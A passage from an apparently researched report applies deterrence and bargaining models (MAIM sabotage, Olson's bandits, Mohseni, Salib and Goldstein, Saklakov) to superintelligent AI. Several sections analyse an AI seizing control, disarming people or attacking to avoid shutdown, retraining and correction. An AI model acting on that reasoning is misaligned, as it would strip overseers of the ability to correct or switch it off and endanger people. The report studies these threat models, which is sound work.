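MIRI thinks the red line is the biggest problem. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at the point where thousands of AIs do AI research without people. MIRI considers that dangerously late, because such research might produce a superintelligence before anyone could respond. Developers also approach the line gradually, so there may never be a clear moment to act. They can't reliably predict what their next system will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence agency knows less than they do. Inspections would help,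 but a state that has to threaten sabotage to get inspections must already know when it would carry out the threat.

MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it. If someone corrupts a training run, the developers can go back to an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the AI war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often slowed each other down but never stopped AI development, though MIRI admits the sample is limited.

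Delay may not be enough if the prize is very large. Suppose a project costs 10 and would bring its owner 1,000 if it succeeded. If sabotage stopped it 90% of the time, the owner would still gain 90 on average after costs. Sabotage would have to succeed 99% of the time to bring that gain down to zero. A rival could strengthen the deterrent by threatening wider attacks, but this would be deterrence by punishment against a country that may have nuclear weapons. MIRI would instead draw red lines much earlier, around the manufacture of advanced chips or the building of very large data centres. Those activities are easier to monitor, but the world would wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

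In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, reply that many of the dangers critics attribute to MAIM come from the race itself. They say states would consider sabotage even if no one had a theory about it, and would be more likely to misjudge each other if they hadn't discussed it beforehand.

They also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would lead to war, and nobody has tried to find out. They say that in most forecasts, automated AI research would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. A state that raced ahead anyway would have to spend heavily to protect its project, and its refusal to negotiate would show others what it intended.

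MAIM's proponents seem right that a vague threat can deter, as the earlier example of the small state that refused inspections shows. Their reply to the point about delay is less convincing, since they mostly say they don't believe a state would race at all costs if it expected such a strong response. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Iran could do far less harm to the United States than China or Russia could, yet the strikes of June 2025 did not prevent a second war eight months later.

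Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, has tried to put a number on whether MAIM will happen. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), takes the case in which the United States leads and China is the saboteur, and breaks it into three claims:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | about 70% |
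| If so, China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage | about 60% |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives a chance of about 25%. The chance would be 39% if each estimate were ten points higher and 15% if each were ten points lower.

Delaney doubts the first claim partly because even a superintelligence might fail to disable all of China's nuclear weapons. If dozens survived, the United States could not safely do as it liked, and the shift in power would be much smaller than MAIM assumes. China may also think it can catch up, perhaps by stealing the American system. Delaney treats whether MAIM is desirable as a separate question, which depends on how bad a nuclear war would be and how much a slower race would help people build AI safely.

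### What states without leading AI projects could do

Countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea can't win a race to superintelligence, but they could work together to stop anyone from winning it. One plan is for a coalition of such middle powers to restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with any country that refuses to join. Its members would agree on red lines for AI research and a penalty for crossing each one, from sanctions up to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would claim a right to use force in self-defence. The coalition would start work once its members had at least 20% of the world's population and 20% of its economic output.

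The members would make their threat easier to believe by fixing the penalties in advance and imposing them together. No country would have to face a superpower's retaliation alone, although each might still hope the others would bear most of the burden.

Timing matters a great deal to such a coalition, because sanctions that deter a superpower early on may not deter it once its project looks likely to succeed. Suppose the superpower values superintelligence at 1,000 and the harm from sanctions at 200. If it thinks its project has a 10% chance of success, the expected gain is 100, which is less than the harm. If it later puts the chance at 50%, the expected gain is 500, which is more than the harm.

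Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests that middle powers should bargain for a share of the benefits instead. It expects American companies to build superintelligence, but thinks the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and some European countries supply advanced chips or the equipment to make them. They could keep supplying the United States in return for access to the best American AI, and threaten to sell to China if the United States refused.

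This threat works only if China is a real alternative and the allies are willing to turn to it. Even if the United States agreed, it might go back on the deal once it had a superintelligence and no longer needed the allies' chips. Forethought suggests that the allies guard against this by demanding kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States cut off their access. In Fearon's terms, the switches would preserve some of the allies' power in the second period. But the allies would have to be willing to use them against a much stronger country, and the switches would have to keep working even though a superintelligence would have every reason to disable them.

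Forethought suggests that middle powers could, as a fallback, insist on a superintelligence that refuses to help anyone attack or subjugate them. This would bind the United States only if it could not retrain the system, switch it off or build another without the same restriction. Forethought concedes that Americans might think it insane to hand over that much control. The middle powers would also get less for their cooperation the longer they waited, because the United States would be moving further ahead.

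### How a leading state could reassure the others

The leading state has its own reason to want rivals to believe such a promise, since they might otherwise attack out of fear while they still can. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

They describe two difficulties. The power-shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might be trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. The type-shift problem is that the country's intentions may change, because new leaders take over or the same leaders want more as more becomes possible.

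A rising state can't prove its good intentions by spending money. Suppose a restrained state would gain 100 by avoiding a preventive war, while an aggressive one would gain the same 100 plus another 500 from what it could seize later. The restrained state would spend at most 100 on a signal, and the aggressive state would be willing to spend the same amount to avoid war until it was stronger.

A state could bind itself with a public promise, but the penalty for breaking it would have to exceed the 500. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments would have little power to punish a state that dominated them all. New laws could at least make a surprise attack harder to order, for example by requiring the president to consult Congress first or by closing the gaps that let covert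 operations go unreported.

A more promising idea is for the United States to hand over something valuable that it would lose by attacking. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to strike the host and its intended victim at the same time. Deciding how many chips would be enough is harder, since any number that Congress would accept today might seem small to a country with a superintelligence.

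The United States could also restrict the AI itself. AI companies already write documents, called model specs, that describe how their systems should behave, and these could require the systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. But developers can't yet guarantee that a system will follow its spec. Rivals would also need to know that nobody had changed the system afterwards, that the United States had no secret systems, and that the restricted system wouldn't help build an unrestricted successor. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that could fire only in response to aggression, but these would need technology that doesn't exist.

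None of these measures would fully reassure a country that was certain of being attacked, but rivals are unlikely to be certain. They may doubt that AI can give anyone such an advantage, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that it would use it against them, and they may expect to catch up later. In the ten-period example, a rival with a 30% chance of winning would get 290 by fighting now and at most 110 by waiting. If the leading state promises to leave it half of everything after the first period, the rival does better by waiting if it sees at least a 41% chance that the state will keep its word.

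Patell and Guest warn that some of these measures could alarm the countries they are meant to reassure. If a government announces new rules for weapons designed by AI, its rivals may conclude that it expects to have such weapons soon.

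## Making seizure unprofitable without the power to hurt

Threats can't deter an attacker that can win without losses or warning. The weaker party can still lower V, the value of the prize, by keeping little worth taking, or raise L, the value of leaving it alone, by supplying something that an attack would cut off.

Making seizure unprofitable is close to deterrence by cost, since the stronger party again holds back because attacking would leave it worse off. But it would lose only what the victim provides, so the protection lasts only while it wants that. Suppose it could seize land worth 20, but doing so would lose it goods worth 50 that the people living there supply and that it can't get elsewhere. It leaves them alone. If it learns to make the goods itself, it no longer has that reason to hold back, and it takes the land. A weapon with an expected harm of 30 would have protected these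 people in both cases, unless a surprise attack destroyed it first. Supplying needed goods can protect them even from an invincible attacker.

Poverty can also protect people. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) observes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to subjugate other tribes or keep slaves, because captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own needs to make guarding them worthwhile. This doesn't help against an attacker that wants the land rather than the people.

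### Roving and stationary bandits

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China and taxed it heavily. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for suppressing bandits and defeated the fairly large army of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. This puzzled Olson, because the bandits soon moved on, while Feng robbed the same people continuously.

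Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind. People who expect to lose everything produce very little, so there is soon little to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more by taking only part of what people make, because they then have a reason to make more. He also gains by preventing murder and keeping order. Olson calls this an "encompassing interest" in the territory and compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

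The ruler's interests only partly match his subjects'. Suppose a tax rate of one third brings him the most revenue. He then gets a third of any increase in national income, so he pays for public works only if each dollar spent raises that income by at least three dollars. His subjects as a group would gain from any project that raised national income by more than it cost. He also keeps raising taxes until the last dollar he collects costs the country three dollars of income.

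A ruler's restraint depends largely on how long he expects to stay in power. He profits from confiscating anything that is worth more now than the tax it would yield in his remaining time. If a mill is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax, a ruler who expects 15 more years will leave it alone, but one who expects five will take it. A ruler with no future behaves like a roving bandit. An autocrat may promise not to confiscate anything, but nobody can hold him to it, because he can overrule any judge. Olson suggests that subjects therefore have a sincere reason to wish their king a long life, since a king who expects to rule longer has less reason to take their property.

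### Trading on credit with bandits

*Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) studies people who faced robbers who didn't settle down. In the second half of the nineteenth century, caravans of typically 70 or 80 people carried cloth, alcohol and guns into the interior of west central Africa and brought back ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for export. A caravan was often stronger than the villages it visited, partly because caravans were the villages' only source of guns, and it could get back near the coast before anyone caught it. The villagers couldn't easily leave, and refusing to trade wouldn't have stopped a caravan from taking what it wanted.

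They could control how much there was to take. The table gives one set of payoffs for the caravan that fits Leeson's model.

| Caravan's choice | Village has a full store | Village has a nearly empty store |
|---|---|---|
| Stay away | 10 | 10 |
| Plunder | 30 | 5 |
| Trade | 20 | 20 later, if it pays in advance |

A caravan plunders a village's store when it is full. When the store is nearly empty, plundering it isn't worth the journey, but the caravan can pay in advance for goods the villagers will gather later. It will do so if it prefers 20 later to 10 now, which requires a discount factor (the δ in Fearon's model) above 0.5. The villagers have a reason to deliver, because otherwise the caravan will return and take whatever it finds. For example, one trader took ten men and ten goats from a chief who couldn't repay him.

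Villagers usually asked for goods they could use up quickly, such as alcohol and tobacco, so the caravan couldn't take them back. They also repaid slowly, sometimes over years, which kept their stores low. The traders had a reason to keep their debtors alive and to stop other caravans from robbing them.

This worked badly for villages whose wealth was in livestock or slaves, which they couldn't leave ungathered in the forest. If plundering such a village is worth 12, caravans with a discount factor below 0.6 will plunder it and the rest will trade. Leeson thinks this is why headmen demanded tribute before allowing trade. A caravan that came to plunder would refuse to pay, but one that preferred to trade would accept. If one caravan in four plunders the village, and the village loses 8 each time, the other three can cover the loss by paying about 2.7 each. A caravan with a discount factor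 of 0.9 would pay up to 6.

Leeson's evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers. The travellers rarely mention credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a more important part of the trade, but often mention it later, when ivory, rubber and wax had largely replaced slaves. This fits his theory, because villagers could not protect themselves from slave raiders by keeping their stores low. But traders may also have paid in advance because these goods took months to gather. One traveller, Paul Pogge, wrote that people had little inclination to gather them otherwise. The timing fits either explanation, and both may be true.

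### Four positions against an acquisitive superintelligence

Henry Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) applies the reasoning of Olson and Leeson to a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it needs zinc, which people own. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, considers four cases, each meant to put people in a weaker position than the last.

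In the first case, people can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity and computing. They will do so only if imposing the sanction costs them less than the theft does. If a theft costs them 100, they will impose a sanction that costs them 40 but not one that costs them 150. The AI can predict this, so it trades when the sanction would cost them 40 and steals when it would cost them 150. It can also get away with thefts too small to be worth punishing, which Thompson compares to societies tolerating some crime. This case is still deterrence by punishment, while the other three don't require people to be able to hurt the AI.

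In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but other AIs nearby are equally strong. If it takes everything, people permanently move some of their production to a rival's territory. A patient AI therefore takes only part of what they produce, leaving them enough to make staying worthwhile. This works only if the rival takes less than the first AI would, the AIs don't collude, and people can leave with something valuable, which is easier for engineers than for the owners of a zinc mine.

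Leeson found some signs of this kind of competition. One traveller complained that villagers with plenty of cloth from the coast refused to sell to him or asked more than he could afford. But *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) shows that competition between AIs can raise people's share no higher than the value people add to the AIs' production.

In the third case, people have nowhere to go. The AI can take everything at once, after which they have little reason to produce, or it can tax them every period. Suppose stealing yields 100 once and 5 a period afterwards, while taxing yields 30 a period. With a discount factor of δ, the AI taxes if

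**30 / (1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 5δ / (1 − δ)**

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives 95δ ≥ 70, so taxing is worth at least as much as stealing when the discount factor is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. At 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and stealing 145, while at 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and stealing 105.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He warns that attempts to make AI safer by giving it short-term goals could therefore backfire. A patient AI might even commit to a fixed tax or a limit on its share so that people would invest more, but like Olson's autocrat, it would have trouble convincing them that it would keep that commitment.

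A long-lived AI can still be impatient. If a newer system has a 30% chance of replacing it each period, its discount factor can't exceed 0.7, and it steals. It also steals if it can invest what it seizes at a high return. An AI that could double its resources every period would value 30 in the next period at only 15 now, so its discount factor would be 0.5. A superintelligence that is still growing rapidly might therefore be a worse ruler than one that has finished growing.

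In the fourth case, which is Leeson's, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, so people produce just enough to live on and offer to make more if it pays in advance. It pays if it values the delayed goods more than what it would get by ignoring people. By Thompson's own payoffs, people do better with an AI patient enough to pay than under a patient monopolist, because they get the full benefit of trade instead of paying a tax. Yet he treats this as the bleakest case and says people are worse off than under the monopolist. He lets people withhold production here but gives them no choices in the tax case.

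It is doubtful that people could withhold production, because a superintelligence might be able to make them work. Leeson's caravans couldn't do this to the villagers because they couldn't stay. People would also have to act together. As Mohseni points out, if an AI can buy the same thing from several groups, they will undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have had with no agreement.

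Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't impose sanctions, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. These conditions aren't independent, so the conclusion may understate the danger. An AI strong enough to ignore every government could probably also stop people from leaving. Almost all of the argument also assumes that the AI wants what people produce.

### Whether people's work would stay valuable

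Thompson's reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit even a party that is better at everything. Suppose that in a day, an AI running on one computer can do research worth 100 or make ten tonnes of zinc, while a person can make one tonne of zinc and do no useful research. The AI is ten times better at making zinc, but it gives up research worth 10 for each tonne it makes. If keeping the person costs less than 10 a day, the AI gains by letting the person make some of the zinc.

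In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Seth Benzell and Fradkin connect this idea, often put as people trading with ants, to a model from Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025). The model assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. Under that assumption, Restrepo finds that wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. He still thinks much of today's work may never be automated, because computing power will go to tasks that matter more for future growth (Fortune, 2026).

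Other economic models disagree about how long people's work would stay valuable:

- *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) finds that wages stay high while labour is scarce compared with capital, but can collapse before machines are able to do every task.
- *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) is more hopeful about physical work. If automating it takes enough computing, people could keep doing essential physical jobs for a long time, or indefinitely if the supply of computing is limited.
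- *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects people to keep an advantage in a shrinking range of work, such as checking what AI has done and handling situations with unknown odds, but calls the second of these advantages "strictly provisional".

Comparative advantage shows that people's work would be worth something to the AI, but not that it would be worth more than the land, food and energy those people use. If the resources that support the person in the example could instead run computers doing work worth 40 a day, the AI would gain 30 a day by switching. Mohseni notes that the economics writer Noah Smith, who uses comparative advantage to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs, makes an exception for this situation. Mohseni also recalls that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, even though the horses could still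 pull as much as before.

In the tax example, the AI got only 5 per period after stealing everything, because people stopped producing. If it can run the mines and factories without people, it gets more.

| AI's income per period after seizing everything | Discount factor at which it prefers to tax |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 or more |
| 20 | 0.88 or more |
| 25 | 0.93 or more |
| 30 or more | never |

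An AI that can produce as much as it would collect in tax has no reason to keep people as taxpayers. If it can produce more, its patience becomes a danger, because the more it values the future, the more it gains by seizing everything. People then lose their protection even though the AI is no stronger in a fight. Mohseni finds that once an AI doesn't depend on people and they can't hurt it, only its concern for them can keep them as well off as before.

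Thompson suggests that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, and that people could bribe it to limit accidental damage such as pollution. But people would need to offer something the AI wanted. It might still want their land or energy, and could take these instead of accepting them as a bribe.

### Whether being farmed is a good outcome

Olson's case for the stationary bandit compares him with anarchy. For people who are constantly raided, even a heavy tax in return for order can be a great improvement. But people who can already vote out their governments would be worse off under a stationary bandit. Thompson accepts that people would be worse off under an AI that taxed them than under one they could punish, and claims only that they would avoid catastrophe.

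He extends the argument to slavery. A patient owner would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if that increased what it could extract over time, and would avoid pointless cruelty. But it would have no reason to look after anyone whose work is worth less than their upkeep, including many of the old and the sick. Ranchers also decide how many cattle to keep and which ones breed. Mohseni makes a similar point about domesticated species, which survive on terms set by the partner that controls their reproduction.

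A ruler may not want its subjects to prosper. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Stalin and Mao may have been maximising their power rather than revenue, and that a stationary bandit may resist reform for fear that a richer and freer population will overthrow him.

An AI that cared only about revenue could reach the same conclusion. Suppose its discount factor is 0.95. If it keeps people poor and closely controlled, it can safely collect 30 a period, which has a present value of 600. If it lets them become educated and build their own technology, it can collect 40 a period, but each period they have a 5% chance of ending its rule, perhaps by building a rival AI. The present value of that income is about 410, so the AI keeps them poor.

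## Whether people could deter an AI far more capable than they are

If an AI neither needed people nor cared about them, their safety would depend on what they could do to it.

Mohseni models how much harm would be enough. People and the AI divide one unit of resources, and four quantities matter most:

- **x_h** is the share of resources that would leave people as well off as they were before AI. Better technology lowers it, because people can then live equally well on less.
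- **κ** is the AI's capability, meaning how much it would achieve of its own goals if it had all the resources.
- **θ** is its independence, the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without people's help. At 1, it needs nothing from them.
- **γ** is the harm people could do to the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of κ.

Suppose θ is 1 and the AI gives no weight to human welfare. Leaving people a share x costs it xκ, while a conflict costs it γκ. It will therefore accept only shares smaller than γ, and people need a share of at least x_h. They can keep their former position only if

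**γ > x_h**

This is the attacker's calculation from the start of the report, applied to an attacker that is certain to win. The prize is what the AI could make from the people's share, so it grows as the AI becomes more capable.

Suppose people could destroy 50 units of the AI's output by cutting off its electricity and wrecking its chip factories. There is a 20% chance that they would still be able to do so after an attack, and a 50% chance that they would then go through with it. The expected harm is 5 units. (These figures are an illustration and not Mohseni's.)

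| AI's capability (κ) | Share people need (x_h) | Cost to the AI of leaving them that share | Expected cost to the AI of a conflict | Can people keep their former position? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 | No |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 5 | Yes |

In the second row, the AI has become five times as capable, and a threat that used to protect people no longer does. In the third row, technology has also become five times as productive when people use it, so the same threat protects them again.

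"Yes" in the table means only that a suitable deal exists. Suppose people would lose half of their former welfare in a conflict. By Mohseni's formula, they would then accept a share of about 0.04 in the first row, and an AI that bargained hard enough could give them no more than that. In the second row, a peaceful deal is still possible at a share between 0.04 and 0.05, but people would keep at most 62% of the welfare they had before AI. If κ rises above about 130, the AI would rather fight than offer even the smallest share people would accept.

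The AI might also need people a little. If their help added 7% to its output in the second row, attacking them would lose it 7 units from the missing help and another 5 from the conflict. It would then accept leaving people any share below 0.12, as long as that was enough for them to do the work. People's help and the damage they could do in a conflict can therefore deter the AI together, even when neither is enough alone.

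### What the model assumes

Mohseni assumes that a more capable AI will be more independent and that the harm people can do will shrink relative to its output. The first assumption seems likely if robots can eventually build and repair chip factories. The second is less obvious. If people can destroy one data centre in 20, they can destroy 5% of the AI's output however productive its chips are, so γ stays at 0.05. γ falls only if the AI spreads out, protects its hardware or learns to stop attacks. People's safety may therefore depend more on how much of the AI's equipment they can still reach than on how intelligent it is.

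On the other hand, the model compares gains and losses within a single period. An AI that expects to last a long time would keep gaining from the people's share in every later period, but might suffer the harm only once. In the first row of the table, it would gain 2 a period from seizing that share, so it would make up a single loss of 5 in the third period. People would have to be able to do damage that a patient AI couldn't soon repair in order to deter it.

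The model also mostly treats people as one party. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the chips and other supplies that the AI depends on. This group keeps its former position until the AI is 92% independent, even if the AI gives no weight to human welfare. Everyone else needs the AI to give human welfare a weight of 0.81 out of 1 to keep their former position when the AI is only half independent. They need more because Mohseni assumes that they bargain from a weaker position and would lose more in a conflict. Deterrence could also divide people this way, since a government that controlled the means of harming an AI might use them to secure good terms for itself.

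### Indifference and possible rivals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would kill people as a side effect of taking the Earth's matter and energy for its own purposes, even if it didn't hate them. It would also have a reason to act against people directly, because those who had built one superintelligence could build another that might compete with it.

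In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky argues against the hope that an AI with the whole solar system to use would spare the Earth because it is so small. He points out that the Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, but that a man with $170 billion doesn't give a stranger $77 just because it is a similarly tiny fraction of his wealth.

The fact that an AI would lose little by leaving the Earth alone doesn't give it a reason to do so, but it does make the AI easier to deter. If the AI would lose a billionth of its output, people would need to threaten a loss only slightly larger than that.

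But protecting itself against people might also take little of the AI's output. Suppose it could make itself safe by spending a thousandth of its output on keeping copies in many places and building its own power supply. It would then give up at most 0.1% of its output to avert a threat to destroy 5%, because it could protect itself instead. If people needed 2% of the resources, they would be asking for 20 times what protection required. This seems to me the strongest reason to doubt that people could deter a superintelligence for long. The reason is weaker early on, when the AI still runs in a few large data centres and people might notice it building defences.

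The possibility that people will build a rival AI lowers L, the value to the AI of leaving them alone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they will build one that takes half of the first AI's output of 100. Leaving them alone then reduces the first AI's expected output by 5, on top of whatever resources they use. The AI could remove this danger without killing anyone, by taking away their advanced chips. A superintelligence would therefore have good reason to disarm people, and once it had, they would have nothing left to deter it with.

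An AI that cared somewhat about people might still leave them no better off than before AI. In Mohseni's model, the AI divides its concern between its own goal and human welfare, with weights that add up to 1. If it needs nothing from people and has all the bargaining power, the weight on human welfare must be above 0.84 in the first row of the table and 0.96 in the second for people to end up better off. These numbers depend on the units used to measure each side's welfare, so only the increase from the first row to the second is informative.

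That increase depends on a premise Mohseni calls insatiable goals, which is that as the AI grows more capable, it gets ever more value from an extra unit of resources relative to what people get from it. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters. About 42% of them required a weight of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and none did when it didn't. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and aren't probabilities, but they show how much of the pessimistic case rests on this premise.

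### Barnett's case for making a deal

In December 2024, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett published *Consider granting AIs freedom* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that an AI with no lawful way to pursue its own goals has a reason to break free of human control, whereas one that could trade and own property would have a peaceful alternative. Mohseni also credits him with arguing that an AI which no longer needs people has less reason to harm them.

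Suppose the AI in the second row of the table needs only 90 units of output to satisfy its goal completely. It could leave people a tenth of the resources without losing anything it wants, so even a slight risk of harm would deter it from attacking them.

Mohseni accepts this for people who care only about what they consume. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and an AI with a modest goal can still have a reason to resist correction. In a version of the model where people value this control, the weight the AI puts on human welfare must be at least

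**ρg / (ρg + c)**

where ρ is how likely people are to correct the AI if they have full control, g is how much the AI values its goal at the agreed terms, on a scale from 0 to 1, and c is how much weight people put on control. If g is 1 and c is 0.5, an AI that faces a 10% chance of correction needs a weight of 0.17, and one that faces a 50% chance needs 0.5. So the better human oversight works, the more an AI has to care about people before it will put up with it.

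Barnett's argument is more convincing for an AI that people can still hurt. Even if such an AI doesn't care about people, it has to compare what it expects to lose in a fight with what it would give up in a deal. An AI that can win without losing anything has reason to make a deal only if its goals are modest or it values what people offer.

### A prisoner's dilemma between people and AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein examine AIs that people can still hurt. They think current law would push people and these AIs into a war that neither side wants.

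AI companies own their systems and can delete or retrain them at will. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI can't achieve its goals if the company deletes or retrains it, so it has a reason to resist. Since the police and the government would side with the company, the AI has a reason to disable them too. The company benefits from switching the AI off, but anyone might suffer if the AI retaliates.

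Salib and Goldstein represent this with the following payoffs, with the AIs' result first.

| | People attack | People leave the AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs leave people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

An attack by people includes shutting an AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An attack by AIs is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals. As in any prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, so both end up with a payoff of 1,000 when they could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

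Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. That order depends on the assumptions that attackers can seize something valuable, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

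Threatening the AIs with legal penalties doesn't help, because they already expect people to destroy them if possible. As Schelling argued, a threat works only if the target is also assured that it won't be punished if it complies.

A law against deleting AIs might give them something to lose. Suppose it raised the AIs' payoff to 1,500 when people exploited them and they obeyed, and left people with 3,500. The AIs would obey, because rebelling would get them only 1,000. But this result depends heavily on the payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AIs. That would leave people with less than 2,999, and they could get 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone. People would also give up more under such a law as AI labour became more valuable, so the AIs would have reason to fear its repeal.

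### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their property, as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Without property rights, someone could take its earnings, and without the right to sue, its trading partners could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted worse terms.

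The two sides couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Small contracts avoid this problem. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack would end the trading. After 1,667 trades, both sides have earned 5,001, which is more than either could have gained from a one-sided attack.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if an AI is impatient enough, no number of small trades will deter it. With their figures, trade must be worth more than 5,000 to the AI to deter an attack. If the AI values each trade at 99.9% of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. To be deterred, it would have to value each trade at more than 99.94% of the one before. Larger trades would lower this threshold,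 so the problem doesn't defeat their argument.

Trade also doesn't remove the equilibrium in which both sides attack. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total, each side will hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to be peaceful. If trade is worth 10,000, a chance of one in six is enough. Contracts therefore make it easier for two suspicious parties to keep the peace, but each still needs some reason to trust the other.

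Evidence from human societies suggests that trade can reduce conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups could all offer something the others wanted, and an AI may eventually need nothing from people. If both sides can see this coming, they have the problem of the chain store's last town, because people who expect the AI to attack once trade has lost its value have a reason to attack before then.

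Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of "moderate" power, a wide range around the human level. People can reliably control weaker AIs. The strongest could reliably overpower humanity, and might neither need anything from people nor risk anything by attacking them. They add that comparative advantage might keep even a superintelligence out of this strongest group, although the previous section gave reasons to doubt that this would last. In his own work, Goldstein sets aside AIs dramatically stronger than people for the same reason, comparing them to people who step on anthills. The proposal is therefore a way to keep the peace while people and AIs can still hurt each other, and it leaves open what happens afterwards.

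### How the fear of being switched off affects an AI

People's most obvious leverage over an AI is their ability to switch it off. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, shows why this ability could provoke the attack it is meant to prevent.

In the model, an AI earns one unit of reward for each step it keeps running. It values each step at 99% of the one before, and there is a 1% chance per step that people will shut it down. If it cooperates, it can expect rewards worth about 50 units. If it seizes control, it loses some reward immediately but removes the risk of shutdown, which makes its later rewards worth 99 units. It therefore attacks if the immediate loss is less than 48.75 units.

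The other rows in this table use the same formula with different risks of shutdown.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Cost needed to deter the AI |
|---|---|
| 10% | 89.8 |
| 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.1% | 8 |
| 0 | none |

If people reduce the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1%, an attack needs to be only about a sixth as costly to the AI to deter it. Saklakov assumes this risk is the same whether or not the AI behaves well. If people shut down only AIs that misbehaved, a cooperative AI would face little danger and would have little to gain from an attack. For this to work, people must be able to tell which AIs are misbehaving, and the AI must believe that they can.

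Saklakov also assumes that an attack always succeeds. If a failed attack left the AI with nothing, it would need about a 51% chance of success for attacking to be worthwhile, even if it lost nothing else by attacking. With a 75% chance, a further loss of 24 from attacking would deter it. An AI of moderate power is therefore much easier to deter than the main results suggest.

An AI could be deterred by the damage people would do to it or by its own values, since an AI that hated harming people would lose a great deal by attacking them. Saklakov argues that if the AI loses nothing by fighting, no stable peace is possible, because people will foresee an attack and try to shut the AI down first, and the AI will expect this. The proof is informal and assumes each side knows what the other stands to gain. An AI with good intentions would therefore also have to convince people of them, or they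 might attack it out of fear.

### Why the two sides might misjudge each other

Real people and AIs might know much less about each other than Saklakov's model assumes. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that the two sides would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win.

Suppose a war between two sides would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, and the winner would take the rest. If both think their chances are even, war is worth 40% of the total to each, which leaves 20% to bargain over. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects to get 56% from a war, and no division can give both sides that much.

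Goldstein gives several reasons to expect this kind of disagreement:

- An AI's score on a test of its abilities can't be converted into its chance of winning a war.
- Nobody has fought a war between people and AIs, and much of it might take place on computer networks. Biological and chemical weapons might have no effect on AIs.
- People don't understand how AIs reach their decisions, and AIs can behave unexpectedly in new situations.
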